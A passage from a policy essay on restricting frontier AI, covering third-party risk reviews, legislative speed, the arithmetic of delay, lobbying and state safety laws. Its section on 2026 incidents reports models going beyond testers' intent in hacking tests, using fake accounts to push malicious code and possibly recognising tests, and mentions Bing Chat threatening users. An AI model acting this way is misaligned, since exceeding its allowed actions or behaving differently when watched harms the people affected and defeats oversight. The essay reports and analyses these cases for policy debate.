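METR reviewed that conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and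 based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

This reassurance is weak because it does not carry over to more capable models. If a model is safe mainly because it is not yet capable enough to do great damage, the next one needs a new safety argument. METR's later work suggests that the safety margin was already thin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

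METR had much better access for this second review, but the public learned little more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Publishing everything would not have settled the matter, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Officials would not find in these reviews either grounds to halt a project or assurance that the next one was safe.

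### Laws take years and models take weeks

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The original text had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. The Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Britain's promised AI bill had still not appeared after more than two years.

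Over seven months of 2026, Anthropic announced four models in the Mythos line. Mythos Preview came on 7 April and Mythos 5 on 9 June. METR published evaluations of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The average gap was about ten weeks. At that pace, Anthropic would announce roughly 27 new models between the proposal and enforcement of a law as slow as the AI Act, though some would be small updates.

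METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It had reached that view by 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence and only three weeks after the evaluation of Mythos 5.1. Any member of Congress who studied the newest public model that day was already behind what the company was testing.

In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. He worried that even the measures governments had recently begun to take were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

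Amodei also explained why Anthropic had not asked for binding rules sooner. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected that models might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on their own, but it did not know what form those risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. So Anthropic supported disclosure laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, hoping the information would help legislators write better rules later. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here" and wanted compulsory outside tests and a government power to block the release of models.

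In the essay, Amodei accepts that AI may soon need stricter controls, more like those on nuclear materials, but he advises governments to design policy for the dangers emerging now and only lay the foundations for stricter rules. This leaves part of the problem unsolved, because if each law takes years and addresses the dangers visible when drafting begins, it will always arrive late. Amodei also runs a company that would have to obey the stricter rules, so his advice to delay them deserves more scrutiny than his advice to adopt milder ones now.

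Governments can move quickly when they already have the legal power to act. The Commerce Department put Fable and Mythos under export controls three days after their release, although it never made its evidence public. A legislature could grant a power in advance and specify what findings are needed to use it, so that the slow work is done before an emergency. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model from the European market works roughly like this.

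### What a year of delay costs

Even a perfectly designed delay has a downside, because it postpones the technology's benefits. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, has tried to make a rough estimate of this downside. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so the average person's annual risk of death is 0.75 per cent. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 per cent annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which is roughly 10 per cent over a century.

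Suppose that safe superintelligence would remove these background risks entirely, which is the assumption most favourable to haste. Let *b* be the background risk in a year, *p* the chance that building superintelligence now ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance if everyone waits a year and uses the time for safety research. Waiting gives better odds of surviving when:

(1 − b) × (1 − q) > 1 − p

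When *b* is small, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the AI risk by more than about *b* × (1 − *p*). If *p* is 20 per cent, the cut must be about 0.6 percentage points for the delay to be worthwhile for the average living person, but only about 0.08 points for civilisation. Carlsmith puts the threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, and thinks that safety research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

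The starting risk matters less here than how fast it falls. A delay without progress on safety leads to deaths and achieves nothing, however dangerous the technology is. If the risk is already low, a long delay becomes hard to justify. Suppose the AI risk is 1 per cent and a ten-year pause would eliminate it. The average person's background risk of death over those ten years is about 7 per cent, so the pause would leave people alive today worse off. For civilisation, the benefits and harms would be roughly equal. Carlsmith therefore criticises campaigners who favour restraint even at a risk of 1 per cent or less, or who would lift a ban only after something like a formal proof of safety.

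The background risk can also change during the delay. Waiting is more harmful if AI makes it easier to create a pathogen, since each further year becomes more dangerous, and less harmful if weaker AI tools help to cure diseases or prevent pandemics in the meantime.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses a similar model to argue for greater haste. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ageing and death. He considers only people who already exist, and assumes that a successful superintelligence would greatly extend and improve their lives. On his simplest model, which compares only life expectancy, going ahead would be worthwhile even if the chance of catastrophe were 97 per cent. The later models add safety progress, the quality of life and a preference for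 sooner benefits, and still often favour accepting a high risk. For many settings, the best course is to move quickly to general AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). By Carlsmith's account, the longest delay that Bostrom's models generally support is a few years.

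Carlsmith accepts much of the method but calls leaving out future people "a morally glaring omission". Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, so anyone who gives those generations much weight should compare the AI risk with the 0.1 per cent figure rather than the 0.75 per cent one, and should accept a longer delay. Carlsmith also doubts that Bostrom has described what living people want. Bostrom concedes in the introduction to the version posted on a discussion forum as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the exercise is narrow, and that a full judgement would have to include other important factors, such as the risk to humanity's future.

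For governments, the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because even a brief pause at the last moment requires somebody who can call it and make every leading developer comply. Bostrom's conclusion counts against a long ban starting today, but it does little to justify a government having no way to stop development. Carlsmith calls acquiring that ability "building the brakes". The calculation also assumes that a delay works perfectly and ends when it should. Carlsmith thinks the harder question is whether real restraint is feasible, especially between countries.

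### The case for waiting

Many critics of early restriction reject this kind of arithmetic because nobody knows the value of *p*. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from general AI is not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but an estimate of the risk of human extinction rests on theory and intuition, and experts who share much of the same information give very different answers. A state that bans a valuable activity because of such an estimate could use the same reasoning to ban almost anything.

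Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader position in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to learn how to use a new tool. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill people, caution and existing rules slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to notice problems and correct them. They also argue that a highly intelligent system does not automatically gain power, because people can limit its permissions, monitor what it does and install circuit breakers, as engineers do with other hazardous machinery.

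They advise building resilience, meaning defences that help whether or not the worst predictions are right. For example, better software security protects a hospital from both human hackers and AI agents. They think trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands could do real damage. It would concentrate power in the companies and officials who hold the licences, and leave everyone else unprepared if a model leaked.

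This is a serious argument, and its advice on resilience has held up well. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it let defenders use Mythos Preview to fix their software first. But the expectation of slow change fits some dangers less well. Mythos Preview found software flaws without any hospital or bank having to adopt it, and developers use new models in their own research straight away. Hacking and loss of control could both begin with these early uses, before slow adoption elsewhere offered any protection.

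Others argue more narrowly about how much evidence regulation should require. When California's legislature passed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for rules based on evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to establish first how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. In "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" (2024), seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued that more drastic policies should require stronger evidence of risk, though they did not oppose regulation in general.

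Early laws can also be ineffective or have unintended effects. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) points to proposals in Utah and Washington that would make chatbot companions remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Nobody knows whether this helps, and users may learn to ignore every notice, including the important ones. Definitions written for today's systems may not fit later ones, and compliance costs can protect large companies from small rivals. Frazier wants laws to require data on whether they work and to expire unless legislators renew them. He would reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier".

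That last condition is a problem because, for some dangers, the proof would be the disaster itself. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of proof systematically favours inaction and can stop the evidence from appearing. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many of them depend on the industry for money or jobs. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen authors of "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" had company ties that the article did not originally disclose. A later note said only that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

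They also quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. The striking resemblance to recent statements about AI shows that interested parties can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that every such demand is dishonest. There is also no record for superintelligence comparable to the large studies of smokers' deaths that existed by 1965.

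While the evidence is missing, Casper and colleagues want the first AI laws to make companies produce information, and they set out 15 goals for such laws. Frazier, who wants proof before intervention, accepts that developers have no clear business interest in disclosing some important details of their training. Both sides could therefore support compulsory disclosure. Anthropic's redactions in November show why it might be needed, since METR could see the most informative evidence but could not show it to legislators. Disclosure alone does not justify a ban, because someone still has to decide what finding would be bad enough to stop a project.

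### Whether the incidents of 2026 were warning shots

Some people expect that decision to become easier after a warning shot, meaning an incident alarming enough to change policy but small enough for society to recover from. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents looked like good candidates.

Companies and testers quickly changed how they worked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had made a series of changes and was planning an independent review with METR. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during hacking tests, and the model had gone beyond what its testers intended in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

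Warnings like these can also go unnoticed for months. One of Anthropic's four cases dated from January 2026, but the company found it only in August, and a regulator who depended on the company's reports could not have learned of it from them any sooner. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a whole set of tests with internet access. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

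The meaning of the incidents was also disputed. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test environment and not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a list of criticisms by the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the company later retreated from that position. Amodei replied that the company could have handled the matter better. By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming a security failure and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute also disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training may explain it, or the models may have recognised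 the test.

Governments responded much less to the break-ins of July and August than to the earlier news about hacking, which had led to an executive order and export controls. By December, the break-ins had led to no federal restriction. The evidence about hacking was easier to check, and officials already had powers to use against foreign hackers. The break-ins happened during tests, with the usual filters switched off, and did little apparent damage. People could see them as a loss of control or as a badly configured test, depending on what they were inclined to believe.

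A contained incident can even be reassuring. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite that record as one reason engineers neglected the warnings before its tenth launch.

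## Money, jobs and votes: the domestic politics of restriction

Even with good evidence, a restriction needs politicians who will vote for it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such votes can be hard to get. When a policy hurts a few organisations badly and helps millions of people a little, the organisations have good reason to fight it. Each person it helps has almost no reason to campaign for it, because they can benefit from other people's campaigning without joining in, which economists call free riding.

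In simplified form, contributing to a political campaign pays off only if:

Δ × b > c

Here *c* is the cost of the contribution, Δ is how much it changes the chance of success, and *b* is what success is worth to the contributor. Suppose that a law would cost each of five AI companies $2 billion and be worth $100 to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $25 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion. If a $20 million campaign makes the law five percentage points less likely to pass, a single company would gain $80 million on average after paying for the whole campaign. A citizen who gives $20 to an equally effective campaign for the law raises its chance of passing by about one in 20 million, an expected benefit to that citizen of $0.000005.

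Preventing a catastrophe is worth far more than $100 to each person, but even if the law were worth $100,000 to everyone, the citizen's $20 would bring an expected return of only half a cent. People not yet born, who matter so much in Carlsmith's calculation, cannot contribute at all.

Olson allowed that, as an exception, one member of a large group may pay for the whole effort if that member has a big enough stake. His theory therefore predicts that restrictions on AI will usually fail unless someone rich wants them enough to pay for the effort.

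### Lobbyists and super PACs

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, more than any other big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). These are small sums for the companies involved; OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are each worth close to $1 trillion (Campaign Legal Center, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026).

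Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI oversimplified when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic, which wants the government to be able to block releases, outspent Nvidia on lobbying in the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). It nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of the year to $3.53 million, compared with $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the *Financial Times*.

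The industry is also divided over elections. Much of its election money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms, according to figures in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. It spent $37.6 million across 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. OpenAI says it doesn't direct the network.

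The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its Democratic arm had spent $18.49 million by 1 December (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026), and its Republican arm $7.88 million (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026). Anthropic employees gave the network's super PACs about $3.2 million, including $1 million from Dario Amodei (Citation Needed, *Public First*).

Much of the rest came through Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. In June it said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it influenced federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The condition keeps Anthropic's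 money out of federal campaigns, but the gift may let the nonprofit spend more of its other donors' money on them.

| Race | What the AI networks did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future spent about $5 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
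| Colorado 8th District | Public First spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Buckhout lost to Don Davis (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

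Bores sponsored New York's AI safety law, and his race was meant to warn other legislators. It is hard to say that it did, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and promised after winning to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, Fortune (2026) reported. Leading the Future succeeded in defeating Bores, while Public First and its allies lost the most expensive race they entered.

The networks' high overall success rates mean little. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by the summer, 25 had won their primaries, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. But many were already favourites, and Molly White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) calls backing them a "back the winners" strategy, which the cryptocurrency industry also used. White found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI groups had supported the losing side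 in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

By then the AI groups had become cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published a few days before the vote, reports that only 5 per cent of the two main networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. According to Stan, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. The money may still have had an effect that election results don't show, for example if legislators dropped bills to avoid facing a well-funded opponent.

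### Shares and construction jobs

The costs of restricting AI would spread more widely than in Olson's account, which assumes that a policy's costs fall on a few. Axios reported that by July 2026 roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that those shares made up a record third of the country's wealth. A ban that lowered share prices would hurt pension savers as well as founders.

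The richest tenth of households own almost nine-tenths of American shares, so losses from a fall in share prices would be very uneven. But a sudden fall could also cut spending and jobs elsewhere in the economy, which few presidents would want to risk before an election. The economist Jason Furman calculated in September 2025 that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of American GDP but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth in the first half of that year. He cautioned that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would probably have produced some growth elsewhere.

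Workers have interests on both sides of the debate over restriction. Many fear that AI will replace them, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported California's first attempt at an AI safety law. But building data centres creates jobs for electricians and construction workers. Transformer reported in June that labour unions had helped defeat bills restricting data centres in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania.

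### What happened to the state safety laws

With Congress deadlocked, most fights over binding rules have taken place in the states. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. From 2026 the developer would also need an independent audit every year.

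OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. They argued that it would drive companies out of California and discourage developers from publishing open weights, since developers might be held liable for what strangers did with their models. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

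Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The veto fits Olson's theory, but that doesn't prove lobbying caused it. Newsom's technical objection was reasonable, although regulating smaller models would have made the bill much broader and probably less popular with the industry.

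A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require audits or a shutdown mechanism, and it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

New York's RAISE Act was similarly narrowed after the legislature approved it. The version that passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought most of the text into line with SB 53.

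| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main size test, besides 10²⁶ operations | $100 million training cost | $100 million training cost | $500 million annual revenue | $500 million annual revenue |
| Bans release of an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
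| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute; 30% for repeats | $10 million; $30 million for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |

In both states, the final law kept the disclosure duties but not the clause that would have restricted what AI companies could do. Large companies have less reason to resist disclosure because it costs them relatively little. Such laws may still become stricter over time. By June 2026, according to Transformer, the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, which requires outside auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety plan.

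### The drive for preemption

Companies that lose in one state legislature can ask the federal government to override all the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Its most prominent Republican opponent was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, where musicians had won a state law against AI imitations of their voices. The AI industry was well organised, but so was the music industry, which opposed the clause along with child-safety groups and state officials who wanted to keep their powers. Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

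Trump then acted alone. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list. He also called for a federal law to preempt conflicting state rules, but exempted child safety and several other subjects from that proposal. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so this one relies on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. The White House also directly pushed a Utah legislator to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

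The Great American AI Act offered federal audits in exchange for preempting state AI laws for three years, though states could still regulate how people deploy models. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that this trade was worth accepting because it would start to build the federal capacity that AI oversight needs. Critics replied that preemption would stop states from strengthening their safety laws before Congress had passed any of its own, and some also feared it would threaten state child safety rules. Transformer reported that some senior Republicans thought the preemption clause too narrow. Byron Donalds, the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida, openly disagreed with Trump about overriding the states.

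This dispute matters for restriction because the legislatures that have approved strong rules are state legislatures. A federal law that preempted state rules and required only disclosure would make it harder to introduce a bill like SB 1047 again.

### The government as customer and promoter

The federal government would have a conflict of interest in regulating frontier AI because it buys the technology and relies on it for growth and military strength. It might also become a part-owner, as officials have reportedly discussed taking shares in the leading companies. Ten members of the administration may together have held up to $43.8 million in stock in SpaceX or its AI business, xAI, according to Transformer. Some people who favour restriction also support public ownership. Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would take half the stock of major AI companies as a tax. Such a fund would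 give citizens a share of the profits, but also give the government a financial reason not to stop the companies' work.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is one example of this conflict. Anthropic already supplied Claude for military use, but wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

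Anthropic sued over two parallel designations, made under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

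The government has a serious argument. Voters choose the people who command the armed forces, so a private company arguably should not decide which lawful operations go ahead, and especially should not be able to switch off a tool during one. But this dispute was partly over limits on dangerous uses of AI, and the government used its buying power to fight those limits. A rival company that saw this would have a good commercial reason to set fewer limits.

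The same government still wanted the technology. Transformer reported that by June the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos for offensive hacking, possibly with the help of Anthropic staff embedded there. That month the Commerce Department also put Anthropic's newest models under export controls, so being a customer does not always make an agency lenient. Officials may be strictest about models they want to keep from others, and have less reason to slow the development of models they want for themselves.

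The early nuclear industry had a similar problem. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress gave the regulatory work to a separate body in 1974. The congressional committee that Senator Slotkin wants to copy for AI enthusiastically supported nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A similar committee for AI would bring expertise but might not be cautious.

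### What voters want and what they vote on

Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI regulated. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 80 per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far.

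In a more recent Quinnipiac poll, reported by Newsweek in December 2026, 91 per cent wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. "Guardrails" is easy to support because the word doesn't suggest giving anything up. Gallup's result is more informative because Gallup mentioned slower development in its question. The closest evidence on support for an actual ban comes from the Future of Life Institute, which supports one. In its autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

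Support for a particular bill depends heavily on how the pollster describes it. In the summer of 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that roughly 60 to 70 per cent of Californian voters supported SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. In its question, the Chamber warned of fines on small startups, "state bureaucrats" and lost jobs. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so their answers largely reflected the description they were given.

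Until 2026, few Americans based their votes on AI policy. When Gallup asked an open-ended question about the country's most important problem, usually only about 1 per cent or fewer mentioned technology. A politician could therefore oppose a popular AI law and lose very few votes. The super PACs seemed to know this and campaigned on other subjects. Leading the Future attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in Texas the group promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" in an advertisement that never explicitly mentioned AI.

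The midterms made AI a bigger issue, though mainly through data centres. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In South Carolina, Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races. Some in the industry denied that the results were a verdict on AI, according to *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026). They have a point, since Democrats won many seats where AI was not a prominent issue.

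It is much less clear that fear of catastrophe changed many votes. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their own area, but mostly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons. Mallory McMorrow, who ran for the Senate in Michigan with an unusually detailed AI agenda, did not win the Democratic nomination, though one primary is weak evidence, especially as voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates.

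Local anger over data centres could still slow frontier AI by limiting where developers can install chips. In June the New York legislature approved a one-year moratorium on new data centres. But such measures apply regardless of what a model can do, and a developer can often build in another state. Voters who are satisfied once a data centre goes elsewhere may not support a limit on training.

### Whether the largest companies want regulation

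The opposite charge is that the leading companies want strict rules because small rivals could not afford to follow them. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which people now call regulatory capture. In October 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Timothy Carney's column *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) went further, arguing that big companies don't need to capture these rules because they created them. According to Newsweek, Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, complained that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who pass them.

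There is some evidence that AI regulation can serve the interests of the leading companies. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency for powerful models in May 2023, when OpenAI was the clear leader. Compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers and safety staff, which weigh more heavily on a small company. Rules against open weights would also remove free competitors to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The state laws that survived were fairly close to what Anthropic had said it could accept.

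OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which leading companies should have welcomed if they wanted strict rules as a barrier to entry. The largest election network, whose donors include OpenAI's president, campaigns for lighter regulation. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they do almost nothing to keep startups out. Anthropic's motives are harder to judge because it asks for stronger rules, which might suit a company that already spends heavily on safety. But it has also asked for a government power to block releases, including its own, and it lost 18 days of sales from Fable when officials used a similar power against it.

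A company can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer the version of a law that suits its business. On this evidence, large companies have done more to weaken the rules than to turn them against small rivals. The revenue tests spare startups the cost of compliance, but they also exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model before it has many customers.

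## Writing a rule that catches the dangerous project

Revenue is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so most laws on frontier models also contain a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this choice in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and many useful abilities, such as finding flaws in software, also help attackers. A regulator can apply the rule before the model exists, and outsiders can check the reported compute against the number of chips and the running time. A high threshold also exempts almost every company and university, because training runs that large are so expensive. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, not to decide what a developer must do about the risks.

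The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while American officials and legislators have mostly chosen 10²⁶. When President Biden used the higher figure in October 2023, no known model had reached it, so the reporting duty he imposed applied only to future models. EU negotiators agreed on the lower figure two months later, and it probably already covered OpenAI's GPT-4, which outside researchers estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵. The EU threshold is also less rigid, because a developer above it can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can place a model below it under the same duties if it judges that model equally capable.

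Two American proposals from the summer of 2026 differ in the same way. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which the company published alongside Amodei's June essay, sets the threshold at 10²⁵, while the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, sets it at 10²⁶. Obernolte introduced the bill in July with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

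| Law or proposal | Compute line | Further test of the company | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | The Commission, up or down |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | For the main duties, over $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | For the middle tier, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The Commerce Department, upwards only |
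| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Not settled; an agency would review the criteria yearly |

### Why a fixed line goes out of date

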